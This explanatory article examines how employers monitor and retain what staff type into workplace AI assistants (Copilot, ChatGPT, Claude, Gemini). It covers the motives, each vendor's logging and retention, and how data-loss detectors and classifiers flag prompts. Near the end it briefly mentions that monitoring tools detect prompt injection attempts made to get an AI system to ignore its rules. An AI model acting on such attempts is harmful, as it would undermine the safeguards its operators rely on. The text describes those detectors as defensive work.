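# Employer monitoring of what staff type into workplace AI tools

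## What is prompt monitoring, and why do employers do it?

Prompt monitoring is when an employer records, searches or automatically checks the prompts its staff give to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. A prompt here means any text a person types or pastes into the assistant, or any file they upload. Employers have monitored email and web traffic for decades, and prompts are something new for them to monitor. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees, half said they used AI in their jobs at least now and then, and 28% said they used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

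Suppose a customer service worker pastes a complaint into an AI assistant and asks for a polite reply. The complaint contains the customer's name, an order number and a description of what went wrong. The worker adds that the customer is probably right and asks how the company can apologise without admitting fault.

Copies of all this can end up in several places. The AI vendor receives the text because its systems have to process the prompt to answer it. The employer's security software may inspect the text on its way out. This software often does data loss prevention (DLP), which means it looks for sensitive data leaving the organisation and warns the worker, blocks the transfer or reports it. The employer's archive for compliance staff and lawyers may also keep a copy. Microsoft's system copies Copilot prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the worker's own mailbox, where compliance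 staff can search them, according to Illingworth's *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (2026). Archives can also collect from another company's assistant. In November 2026 Archive Intel, which sells record-keeping to investment advisers and brokers, connected its archive to Claude so that firms could capture employees' chats for supervision (Almazora, *Archive Intel ties compliance archive to Claude, other AI assistants*, 2026). The connection uses a compliance interface, through which an AI vendor passes conversation records to the employer's own security and legal software.

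### Whose account, and how much of the record

Which copies of a prompt the employer can get depends heavily on whose account the worker used. The employer buys and administers an enterprise account and can often retrieve its conversations, depending on the vendor's logging settings. A personal account belongs to the worker, so the employer has no administrator's access to it, even when the worker opens it on a company laptop. However, security software on that laptop or on the company network may still read the text.

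Personal accounts also worry employers because free consumer chatbots may keep conversations and use them to train later models, as the lawyer Saurack (2026) notes in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*. Paterson (2026) says in *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work* that workers often ignore the difference between paid and free tools. Paterson runs the security vendor Harmonic Security and so has a product to sell, but the surveys below suggest the same. Staff use of tools or personal accounts that the employer has not approved is usually called "shadow AI" or, more plainly, unsanctioned AI use.

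Monitoring also varies in depth. Usage analytics count activity per person or per team, such as messages, cost or tokens (the small chunks of text by which vendors meter use), but leave out the text itself. An audit log records who did what and when, and may also include the text. With the text, a manager can learn that the worker with the complaint thinks the company was in the wrong, not just that they sent forty messages on Tuesday.

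Many employers seem to know how many staff have logged in to their AI tools, but little else about how staff use them. The News International's *Does your company know what employees put into ai tools?* (2026) cites an executive at Teramind, a company that sells employee-monitoring software. In the executive's account, a chief executive celebrates that 90% of staff have logged in to a new AI tool, someone from the legal department asks what they are typing into it, and nobody knows. The executive reports seeing this at a dozen companies. The story is not implausible, but it comes from someone with a product to sell.

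### Why a prompt can reveal more than an email

People tend to leave things in a prompt that they would cut from an email, such as doubts, bad first ideas and remarks about the boss, because they aren't writing to a colleague. They also explain themselves at length, because an assistant gives better answers when it has the background. Illingworth's examples of what ends up in a work assistant as a result are holiday plans, health questions, an application for another job and a grievance about a manager. Staff might also ask about pay before a salary review.

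Prompts are also useful to an investigator because they can be franker than email. The lawyers Diamond and Sheridan argue in *AI Prompts and Responses* that a compliance officer's exchanges with a chatbot could show a regulator how carefully a firm had thought about a policy, including any shortcuts and misunderstandings. A finished memo would leave out most of that. Evidence is needed to show how much franker people are with a work assistant than in email, if at all, and knowing that their prompts are logged may make them more guarded.

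### Leaks of confidential data

Employers most readily justify prompt monitoring by the fear of losing secrets, and they usually cite an incident at Samsung. In April 2023 Korean media reported that several Samsung employees had put sensitive data into ChatGPT. One had reportedly uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to get minutes. OpenAI could at that time use what people typed into ChatGPT for training, so even a request for meeting minutes looked like a leak. At the start of May the company banned such tools and warned staff that they could be dismissed for breaching its security policies, as Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. Samsung soon described the ban as temporary and promised its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

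Samsung is history now, and the tools have changed. A better picture of what leakage looks like today comes from the Dutch city of Eindhoven, whose council checked a sample of its own outgoing data traffic in the autumn of 2025. Staff had been putting personal details of residents and colleagues into ChatGPT and other AI sites open to anyone. The care and support departments were the main source, and the files included CVs, internal reports and paperwork under the Dutch Youth Act. The council told the Dutch data protection authority on 23 October 2025 and banned public AI sites for its staff the same day. It said at first that it could not establish how much had gone out. In June 2026 the Dutch broadcaster NOS put the figure at more than 1,000 documents in a single month, and reported that the council had asked OpenAI to delete the files and had received no confirmation. Illingworth (2026)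 tells the story in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*

Eindhoven is a strong case for some kind of monitoring, since the council might never have known without the traffic check. But it is a poor basis for estimating a general rate, because the thousand documents come from one employer in one month, there is no total to compare them with, and a council's care departments handle unusually sensitive files. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Dutch authority has separately reported a rise in data breaches from chatbot use at work, though this could reflect more leaks, more awareness of the duty to report them, or both.

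### The duty to keep records in finance

Brokerage firms have a reason for monitoring that most employers lack, because the law already requires them to keep their business communications. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the securities markets, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, oversees brokers. SEC Rule 17a-4, which dates from 1935, requires broker-dealers to preserve the communications they send and receive, including internal memoranda, that relate to their "business as such". Saurack notes that they must usually keep these for at least three years. FINRA's Rule 3110 also requires firms to run a reasonable system for supervising staff.

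It is unsettled whether a prompt counts as a communication, and Diamond and Sheridan set out the arguments on each side. Prompting a chatbot is arguably giving a command to software, much like typing a search query or a spreadsheet formula, and nobody has treated those as records. The rule's words "as such" may also exclude matters on the edge of the business, such as a request for help drafting a compliance procedure. On the other side, the prompt goes to an outside company whose employees may review it, and FINRA already treats what a firm's chatbot writes to investors as the firm's own communication. The exchange also does the job that an internal memo used to do, so losing it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

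The chatbot comparison is weaker than it looks, since a chatbot's messages reach investors and a worker's prompts do not. The argument from "as such" was also weakened in February 2026, when a federal court in Illinois rejected a broker's claims that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and that some of its staff's text messages, about compliance and outside sales, fell outside the rule. The remaining argument, from purpose, seems to me the hardest to answer for prompts that shape a firm's decisions, and much less persuasive for a request to tidy up a paragraph.

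FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) repeats that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs". The report includes a disclaimer that it creates no new legal requirements, so the passage on staff prompts is advice. For chatbots that talk to investors, FINRA expects firms to supervise and retain the sessions under existing rules. The report also lists ways of tracking the actions and decisions of AI agents, meaning software that carries out multistep tasks with little human involvement, that firms may want to consider. FINRA's next annual report, published in December 2026, suggests detailed activity logs for agents, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

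Firms log prompts anyway because the SEC spent several years fining firms whose staff did business over channels the firm did not record, such as text messages. The trade body SIFMA put the total fines above $2.2 billion in a letter asking the SEC to loosen the rules, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. Saurack reports that legal advisers now tell brokers to treat logs of prompts and outputs as business records before any regulator requires it.

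The pressure to save prompts may ease. Diamond and Sheridan think the current SEC is unlikely to bring expensive cases over unsaved prompts. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the SEC's agenda listed a proposal, planned for October, to clarify or remove the "business as such" test. But a later administration may take a harder line, and a firm cannot recover prompts it has discarded, so a cautious compliance department will probably save them anyway.

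### Lawsuits, misconduct and cost

Litigation gives employers outside finance a weaker form of the same incentive. An organisation facing a lawsuit may have to issue a legal hold, an internal order to keep records relevant to the case, which is hard to follow for chats it cannot find. It also has reason to learn what staff have typed before an opponent does. The customer-service worker's question about apologising without admitting fault, for example, is the kind of sentence a claimant's lawyer would want to quote. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a federal court in New York held that documents generated by an AI system were not privileged (protected as confidential between lawyer and client), even if their owner later gave them to a lawyer. Diamond and Sheridan cite the ruling to support the view that prompts are communications, reasoning that privilege could fail only if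 humans were able to read the exchange.

Employers also watch for misconduct. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, reviewed 120 sources and concluded that the main security purpose of workplace surveillance is to detect insider threats, people with legitimate access who damage or expose the organisation's assets. The review cites a figure from the security company DTEX that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property with them. Yet the largest group of insiders in the review meant no harm, and human error accounted for 80% of what they did. The review covers email, web use and system logs, so applying its findings to prompts is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the Samsung employees fit its description of careless insiders.

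The most mundane reason is that employers pay for AI by the licence or by the token and want to know whether anyone uses what they bought. In October 2026 the security company NordLayer offered a tool that shows how much a company spends on tokens and who uses its paid licences, as Udinmwen reported in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026). Usage counts are enough for that purpose, but the same product shows prompts alongside spending, so an employer that buys it to track costs can also read what staff type.

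### How common monitoring is

The most direct figure comes from a May and June 2025 YouGov survey. According to EisnerAmper's *Of Employees Who Use Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2025), 22% of 1,017 US desk workers who had used AI for work in the past year said their employer actively monitored their use of it. EisnerAmper, which commissioned the survey, advises companies on technology and pay, and its press release presents the low figure as an opportunity for employers to set an AI strategy.

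The true share of employers that keep the text of prompts could be well above or below 22%. YouGov asked workers, some of whom may not know that their prompts are archived, while others may wrongly assume that their employer is watching. The question did not distinguish between counting messages and reading them. Everyone in the sample worked full time and had at least a bachelor's degree, and the results are unweighted. The fieldwork is also eighteen months old, and the market has changed quickly since then.

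Other kinds of monitoring are easier to document. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes thousands of employers that track workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications. In the story, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-privacy group, advises anyone using a work-issued machine to expect some monitoring. Her advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how many employers look at prompts.

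Much AI use happens outside employers' enterprise logs. In the EisnerAmper survey, 60% of respondents relied on free AI platforms, 43% used outside tools that their company paid for, and 24% used internal ones (people could give more than one answer). In May 2026, the careers site Resume Now ran a later survey of 1,020 employees on the polling platform Pollfish. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reported that 76% of them used AI tools they had sourced themselves. The two samples differ too much to show a trend.

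Even in brokerage, where the duty to keep records is strongest, only a quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI by December 2026, double the share a year earlier. Some staff at the other firms presumably use it anyway, on accounts their employers do not log.

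## What do AI vendors record, and who at the company can read it?

Usage analytics reveal the least of the records an employer can get with an enterprise account, but they are not anonymous. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* describes a spend report that lists each person's email address, number of requests, token use and cost. The analytics dashboard also ranks the top members by number of chats. A manager with access to it can identify heavy and light users without reading what they typed.

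An employer that says it "keeps logs" could mean records with or without the text of chats. Audit logs from Microsoft and Anthropic leave the text out, while OpenAI's compliance logs include it.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft keeps copies of Copilot chats from Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams in a hidden mailbox folder. The copies include ready-made prompts that the worker only clicked on, and any links and references in the answer. According to Microsoft, neither users nor administrators are meant to open this folder directly. Compliance administrators search it with eDiscovery tools, which find and export records for lawsuits and investigations.

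An investigator can find a worker's Copilot prompts without looking for them. They are stored with the worker's email and Teams messages, so a broad search of the mailbox returns them unless the investigator filters them out, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) on Microsoft's security blog. Someone searching a salesperson's email for a client's name could also find what the salesperson asked Copilot about that client. A keyword search normally returns only the messages that contain the keyword, but the investigator can choose to include the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after. The investigator can separately choose to collect the files Copilot referred to. The audit log records the time, user and app, but not the text of the conversation.

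Copilot also stores information outside the chat. It can save "memories", which are details about a user that it reuses later, and Microsoft keeps these as hidden contact entries in the mailbox. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it, so if Copilot saved a worker's mention of a health problem, that memory would stay until the worker or an administrator deleted it. Copilot Pages, which are documents that Copilot drafts and the user can edit, are stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage system. In Teams meetings, a note-taking agent called Facilitator answers questions in the meeting chat, and copies of those exchanges go into every attendee's mailbox.

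The employer sets a retention policy that determines how long the mailbox copies last. If the policy is 30 days and a worker deletes a chat on day ten, the chat disappears from the worker's screen, but the copy moves to a second hidden folder where investigators can still find it. After day 30, a scheduled job deletes it for good, usually within about a week. Even under a one-day policy, deletion can take as long as 16 days. Microsoft warns that the messages visible in the app do not accurately show what the company has kept.

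When a worker leaves and the company deletes their account, chats that the policy covers move to an inactive mailbox, where investigators can still search them. A line manager would presumably have to ask someone with eDiscovery rights to look. Neither of Microsoft's guides describes a notice to the worker, so telling staff seems to be left to the employer.

### ChatGPT Enterprise

Workers with a company ChatGPT account get a notice when they set it up, and OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* repeats its contents. The administrator may be able to access, export, keep and delete prompts, uploaded files, answers, sign-in activity and conversation history. The administrator may also choose to share this data with OpenAI to improve its models. The notice uses the phrase "may be able to" because the employer's settings and the law determine which of these powers apply, so workers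 can't learn from it what their employer actually does.

OpenAI restricts who can set up access to the text. In an Enterprise workspace, only a workspace owner can create credentials with the sensitive compliance permissions, and administrators do not get them automatically. The credentials connect ChatGPT to the employer's archive, eDiscovery or DLP software. Access then also depends on who can log in to that software, so many more people than the workspace owners may be able to read the text.

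OpenAI launched this connection in July 2024 with eight outside products ready to use it, according to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). The connection gave them time-stamped conversations, uploaded files, memories and the set-up of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that an organisation configures for a particular job. It now covers agents too. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor whose product reads the logs, says they include prompts, responses and tool calls from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the messages of custom agents. They also include the queries ChatGPT sends to connected apps and the results that come back, according to Enkrypt AI. So text that ChatGPT looks up for a worker in a connected app can end up in the log even though the worker never pasted it.

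Until March 2026, the employer's software retrieved conversations from OpenAI as they stood at the time of the request. On 5 March OpenAI released a new system of conversation logs, to which it only adds entries, and scheduled the old method for removal on 5 June. OpenAI keeps the new logs for 30 days and advises employers that want them for longer to download them continuously. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a tool that copies the logs into a customer's own database, gives the same 30-day limit.

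The change probably makes deleting chats less useful to workers. Under the old method, the employer's software could miss a chat if the worker deleted it before the software requested it. OpenAI describes the new log files as "immutable" and says they are available within minutes, which suggests that an entry made in the morning survives if the worker deletes the chat that afternoon, though OpenAI does not say this explicitly. Either way, deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not by itself erase a copy the employer has already downloaded, which the employer can keep for as long as its own rules allow.

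Chats stay in ChatGPT until the worker deletes them or the workspace's retention policy removes them. There is no time limit by default, but Enterprise owners can set one of 90 days or more, according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025). When a worker deletes a chat, it disappears from their view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless security or legal obligations require keeping it longer. Files saved to the worker's Library remain after the chat is deleted and have to be deleted separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

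The workspace's retention policy also applies to the chats of people who leave. Their projects and custom GPTs pass to a workspace owner, but the transfer does not let the owner see the conversations inside, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. The owner could presumably still access them through the compliance connection.

### Claude Enterprise

Anthropic keeps the record of activity separate from the record of text. Owners can download an audit log covering the past 180 days, which lists events such as sign-ins, file uploads and the creation and deletion of chats, with the internet address and device where available. Anthropic says the log identifies each chat only by a code, without its title or content. However, the list of recorded events includes the new name when someone renames a chat, so if a worker retitles a conversation "grievance letter",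 that title might appear in the log.

The simpler of two ways to get the text is a data export, which can be requested by the Primary Owner, the person the organisation designates to manage the account. The export may contain conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns, and is available on both Anthropic's Enterprise plan and its cheaper Team plan. Anthropic tells workers this when they set up their account, according to its *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*.

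Enterprise customers can also use Anthropic's Compliance API. Only the Primary Owner can switch it on. The Primary Owner and other Owners can create the keys that let software use it, but Admins cannot see the settings page, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. With the right key, a security or legal team can fetch and delete chats, files and projects, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*.

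As with ChatGPT, Claude chats often go on to other companies' software. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists more than fifty outside products, including Microsoft's Purview and Paterson's Harmonic Security. In their entries, the security vendors Forcepoint and Concentric AI advertise that they also collect past activity. Chats from before an employer bought any monitoring software could therefore become searchable on the day it is connected, if Claude still stores them.

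#### Agent sessions

Anthropic has extended the Compliance API to sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced this as a beta, still in testing. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* now also lists products including Claude's add-ins for Word, Excel, Outlook and Google Docs and its Chrome extension.

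A transcript contains the worker's prompts, Claude's answers, the actions Claude took, and the text those actions returned. If Claude read a file, the transcript can include the file's contents, though by default only about the first 10,000 characters of each result. Anthropic does not mask passwords or personal data in transcripts, but it leaves out images, PDFs and the model's private reasoning.

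Anthropic makes these records on its own servers as each request arrives and installs nothing on the worker's machine, so the transcript shows what the worker asked Claude to do and what Claude sent back, but not what else the worker did on the computer. Developers' requests can also be missing from these records, for example if the developers run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers AI models.

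Agent sessions on a worker's own machine follow different rules from chats. Anthropic's training material says it records them only while the Compliance API is on, so an employer that switches the API on after an incident cannot read the sessions that led up to the incident. Each recorded transcript is kept for six years unless the organisation has set its own retention period for chats. If a worker deletes a conversation in the Word or Google Docs add-in, the employer can still retrieve the transcript.

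#### Chats and deletion

Anthropic keeps ordinary Enterprise chats indefinitely unless the employer sets a retention period, which must be at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, the period is counted from the chat's last activity. Opening a chat counts as activity, so a worker who rereads an old conversation delays its deletion.

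Deleting a chat removes more in Claude than in Copilot. When a worker deletes a Claude chat, its messages and attached files are deleted too, and the employer sees only an unnamed entry with the deletion date, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. Anthropic clears the chat from its back-end storage within 30 days. It may keep the content for up to two years if its safety systems flag the chat as breaking its usage policy, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* Deleting the chat does not remove a copy that the employer's archive has already collected.

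Claude also has an incognito mode, which keeps a chat out of the worker's own history. Anthropic deletes these chats automatically within 30 days unless its systems flag them, and the administrator can still see them until they are deleted.

### Gemini in Google Workspace

What Google keeps depends on where the worker uses Gemini. Google Workspace, the company's package of Gmail, Docs and other office tools, offers Gemini both as a separate chat app and as a helper inside those tools. In February 2025, Google made conversations in the Gemini app searchable in Vault, its tool for legal searches and record-keeping (Google, 2025). Google said in the same announcement that it retained no prompts or responses from Gemini's features inside the office tools. If that is still so, an employer can find what a customer service worker typed when asking the Gemini app for help with an apology, but not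 what the worker typed to Gemini inside Gmail. The email itself stays in Gmail in both cases.

Administrators and legal staff can use Vault if the organisation has given them access. According to Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app*, they enter up to 5,000 email addresses or pick a whole department, and can set a range of dates. Vault then lists each prompt with its response, the conversation's title, the worker's email address and the time. As in Microsoft's system, an export can include messages from the same conversation within 12 hours of a match. Searches take place inside "matters", which are folders for particular cases, but someone working on one case can search anything their access rights allow.

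Administrators with the right privilege can also see a log of Gemini events across Workspace. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the person, the time, the app, the device and the action, such as summarising an email thread, but not the text of the prompt.

When a Vault retention rule or hold covers a kind of data, an item that a worker deletes disappears from the worker's account but stays available to Vault's users. A deleted Gemini chat is kept this way only if the employer has a rule or hold in force that covers the Gemini app. At the February 2025 launch, Vault could only search and export Gemini chats, and Google said that retention and litigation holds would follow in later releases. Google's guides to searching and logging do not describe any notice to staff.

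### How a legal hold stops deletion

A legal hold suspends the normal deletion schedule. At Microsoft, once the retention period ends, a Copilot chat waits in the second hidden folder until the scheduled job removes it. If the company's lawyers have placed a hold on the mailbox, the job leaves the chat there, and investigators can still search it until the hold ends. The worker may have deleted the chat months earlier and not know that it still exists.

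Holds don't cover Copilot memories, so a worker can delete a memory while a hold is in place. A hold on the mailbox also doesn't cover Copilot Pages, which are stored in SharePoint, so davidrobbins advises adding that location to the hold by name.

An employer that wants to be sure of keeping ChatGPT or Claude chats should take its own copies. OpenAI's logs expire after 30 days, and a Claude user can delete the content of a chat at any time. Lengthening Claude's retention period after a dispute begins will not restore messages that have already expired. Outside archives can store the copies, and OpenAI promoted its first compliance connections partly as a way to support legal holds.

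Vendors may also be legally required to keep data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic make an exception for this in their 30-day deletion promises. The employer doesn't control the retained data, and the worker is unlikely to know about it.

### Plans and accounts without employer access

ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's plan for smaller organisations, is the clearest example of a paid plan that gives the employer no easy way to read chats, though OpenAI's documents are not entirely consistent on this. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that usage analytics do not let administrators read users' chats and that the plan has no data export. The compliance connection is also reserved for Enterprise and Edu, the version for universities. However, the notice to holders of managed accounts, which also covers Business, warns that administrators may be able to access prompts.

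ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded that in May 2026 OpenAI replaced a sentence saying that only end users could view their conversations. The new sentence says that administrators can "view, access, export, and delete" them. ConductAtlas does not name the plan, but the change probably concerns Business or another plan without the compliance connection, because Enterprise administrators could already access conversations through that connection, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the Mozilla Foundation. A worker on a Business account would be wise to assume that the company could access their chats, even if it has no built-in way to do so today.

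When Google added Gemini to Vault, employers on the cheaper Google Workspace editions also had no Vault search for it unless they bought a Vault add-on. The feature was included in Business Plus, the Enterprise editions and some education editions. Claude's Team plan differs because its Primary Owner can export conversations.

Employers also build their own tools on vendors' models, and the vendors' compliance systems mostly don't cover these. Anthropic's Compliance API provides no conversation text for Claude Platform, the service developers use to build such tools, and Enkrypt AI notes that OpenAI's logs leave out the equivalent traffic. The employer can still record everything that passes through these tools, because it runs them.

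An employer's administrator normally can't see anything in a worker's personal account. But if the worker opened a personal ChatGPT account with a work email address, the employer may later claim the domain (everything after the @ sign) and gain access to the account's data. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allow it to link an account with a work address to the employer's enterprise account after notifying the user. The administrator may then be able to see the account's contents.

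An employer can capture what a worker types into a personal AI account on a company device. Microsoft's retention system has a category for "other AI apps", which includes the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek. If the employer sets up a policy to capture content from these apps, Microsoft stores the prompts and responses in the same hidden mailbox folder as Copilot chats, so the employer can find them with the same search.

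### The four products compared

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise | Gemini in Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text captured** | Prompts and responses; memories and Pages separately | Prompts, responses, files, Codex and custom agents | Chats and files; agent sessions if the Compliance API is on | Gemini app prompts and responses; none from inside the office tools (as of February 2025) |
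| **Where** | Hidden folder in the worker's mailbox | OpenAI's servers, plus any copy the employer downloads | Anthropic's servers, plus any copy the employer exports | Google's servers, searchable through Vault |
| **How long** | Employer's retention policy | Chats: indefinitely, or a set period of 90 days or more. Compliance logs: 30 days | Chats: indefinitely, or a set period of 30 days or more. Sessions on the worker's machine: six years by default | Depends on the employer's settings |
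| **Who can get at the text** | Compliance staff with eDiscovery access | Workspace owners, and users of the software they connect | Primary Owner, Owners with a suitable key, and users of connected software | Administrators and legal staff with Vault access |
| **Is the worker told?** | No notice in Microsoft's guides | Yes, at account set-up | Yes, at account set-up | No notice in Google's guides |
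| **After the worker deletes a chat** | Copy stays searchable until the retention period ends, or longer under a hold | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days; log entries probably run their course, and downloaded copies remain | Content goes, but a dated entry remains; exported copies remain | Survives if a Vault rule or hold covers it |

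## How does software decide that a prompt is a problem?

Suppose the complaint that the customer service worker pastes into an AI assistant also contains the customer's card number. If the worker is using an enterprise account, the employer's software can find the number in the vendor's records, but only after the vendor has received it. To stop the number from being sent, or to see what staff type into personal accounts, the employer needs software that checks text before it reaches the vendor.

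Microsoft's Purview tools cover each stage from collecting what an employee types to creating a case file, and Microsoft's public documentation explains most of the steps. Other vendors' products differ in the details but mostly collect text in the same few places and check it in the same few ways.

### Where the software picks up the text

Employers can collect prompts in the browser, on the device or on the network.

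In the browser, the employer can use an extension or the browser's built-in controls. Edge for Business, Microsoft's browser for workplaces, can block a typed prompt that contains sensitive data. Microsoft launched this in 2025 for ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and by June 2026 it also listed Grok, Meta AI, Perplexity and others. The block applies to AI sites that people use without a work sign-in, so it covers a personal ChatGPT account on a laptop the employer manages. It doesn't cover a vendor's desktop app or a browser outside the employer's control.

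Software on the device monitors what people do with data, such as pasting text or uploading a file. According to Microsoft, Purview can warn or block workers who try to share sensitive information with outside AI sites from Windows computers set up for it. A tool that checks only pasted text would catch the card number if the worker pasted the complaint, but not if they read the number off the screen and typed it. Microsoft's check on typed prompts in Edge helps catch such cases.

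A network proxy or gateway inspects traffic between the company and the internet, and can pick up prompts from programs other than the browser. Microsoft gives the example of an employee who installs an unapproved AI plug-in for Word and asks it to summarise a confidential merger document. The gateway has to decrypt traffic to read it, and it misses anything that takes another route, such as traffic from a laptop on home broadband that doesn't connect through the company.

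All three methods check text in transit. Microsoft notes that its policies for unmanaged apps detect data only while someone is sharing or transferring it, so they can't search old chats in a worker's personal account. They also miss a worker who photographs the screen with their own phone and uploads the picture over mobile data.

An employer that hasn't set Purview to capture content from third-party AI apps may know that someone visited ChatGPT but not have the prompt they typed. Microsoft's *Deploy Collection Policies for AI Interaction Locations* rates the effort of turning on this capture as low and the effect on users as medium, because staff may have expected more privacy.

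Tools that read the AI vendor's records, such as those connected to Claude's compliance interface, check prompts after they have been sent. In Anthropic's list of these products, the security vendor Nightfall AI describes its connector as monitor-only, so it can alert an administrator or notify the worker but can't stop the prompt.

### What the detectors look for

Card numbers are among the easier things to detect because they have a fixed format and a built-in check. Most have 16 digits, and the last digit depends on the others through the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. If the total is a multiple of ten, the number could be a real card. The standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

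One in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the checksum used for card numbers, so a long order number sometimes will too. Detectors therefore also look for nearby words, such as "Visa" or "expiry date". Microsoft says the detectors in its Purview software, which it calls sensitive information types, combine patterns, the distance between items and a level of confidence. Employers can also add their own lists of words, such as the code name of an unannounced product.

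Exact matching can tell a customer's card number from the worker's own, which a pattern can't, because the employer gives the software a list of its real records, usually in a scrambled form called a hash. The software scrambles the numbers in the prompt the same way and looks for them in the list. This also works for data with no distinctive format, such as a six-digit customer number that could be mistaken for a price or a date.

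Document fingerprinting does something similar for longer texts. In a typical version, the software splits a document, such as a draft merger agreement, into short overlapping runs of words and stores a number calculated from each run. If a worker pastes two paragraphs of the draft into a chatbot, many of the numbers will match, even if the worker has removed the title and the company names. If the worker summarises the draft in their own words, few or none will match.

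Sensitivity labels are simpler, because the software only has to read a tag, such as "Confidential", that a person or a program has attached to a file. An employer can use these labels to stop staff from uploading any file marked "Confidential" to an AI site. But this method misses unlabelled files, and text copied out of a labelled file usually doesn't carry the label.

These methods look for known data. To find harassment or threats, employers use classifiers, which are machine-learning models trained on examples of such messages. Microsoft supplies classifiers for harassment, threats, corporate sabotage, leaks of confidential information and customer complaints, among others. These classifiers only evaluate messages above a minimum length, which varies by language. Microsoft says they check both the worker's prompt and Copilot's answer.

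A prompt can match even if the worker did nothing wrong. The customer complaints classifier exists because some regulated firms have to track complaints. If an employer applied it to Copilot, the customer service worker's prompt would probably match, because most of the text is a complaint.

Language models can assess the prompt as a whole. A keyword list that includes "kill" would flag a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, while a language model can recognise that the question is about software. Purview uses language models to look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in Copilot, Teams and Viva Engage, Microsoft's workplace social network. The models rate each message's severity, and Purview shows reviewers an alert if the rating is 4 or higher. The models skip attachments and support up to 10,000 characters per message.

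If a worker tells Copilot about suicidal thoughts, the self-harm category could put the message in a compliance reviewer's queue. Whether the worker is then helped or embarrassed depends on whom the employer has chosen as reviewers and what it has told them to do.

Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management- Risky AI usage* (2024) announced that Purview would detect prompts with "sensitive info or risky intent". By April 2026, Microsoft described the signals as prompt injection attacks, which are attempts to make an AI system ignore its rules, and access to protected material, such as copyrighted text. "Risky intent" therefore seems not to cover a wish to resign or a grudge against a manager. Other vendors advertise broader judgements. Dash Security, also on Anthropic's list, says that it extracts the intent of a conversation and can distinguish real threats from harmless activity.

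### Warn, block or record

The employer decides in advance what happens when a detector finds a match. The software can record the match silently, warn the worker, block the prompt, or block it but let the worker override this, often by giving a reason. It can also alert the security team in any of these cases.

Microsoft gives the example of a company that wants to keep its finance team from putting bank details into consumer AI apps. If someone on the team types an account, routing or SWIFT number into ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek or the consumer version of Copilot, Edge blocks the prompt and the security team gets an email. The company doesn't apply the rule to other teams because they have no access to bank details.

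A warning is probably the most useful response for the customer service worker, who can delete the card number, send the rest of the complaint and avoid the mistake next time. If the software silently records the prompt instead, the worker can't correct it and may keep pasting card numbers for months before anyone mentions it.

### From a match to a case file

Purview's Communication Compliance tool checks Copilot conversations for misconduct and rule-breaking. An administrator chooses which workers a policy covers, what it looks for and who reviews the results. The tool scans prompts and responses about once an hour, so it finds problems after the conversation has taken place.

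Microsoft's ready-made template for Copilot, "Detect Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat interactions", covers both prompts and answers, but by default it looks only for protected material and attempts to get around Copilot's rules, according to Microsoft. The card number would not match unless the administrator added a detector for it. The template also sets the review percentage to 100%, which means that reviewers receive every match instead of a sample, but not that they read every prompt.

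Reviewers can read every prompt if the administrator selects all AI apps, leaves the conditions blank and keeps the review percentage at 100%. Microsoft suggests this to organisations that are new to AI and want "to get a feel" for how people use it. Microsoft's training guide *Detect and manage risky interactions in AI apps* repeats the advice and warns that it may produce a large number of messages. Covering AI apps outside Microsoft 365 costs extra.

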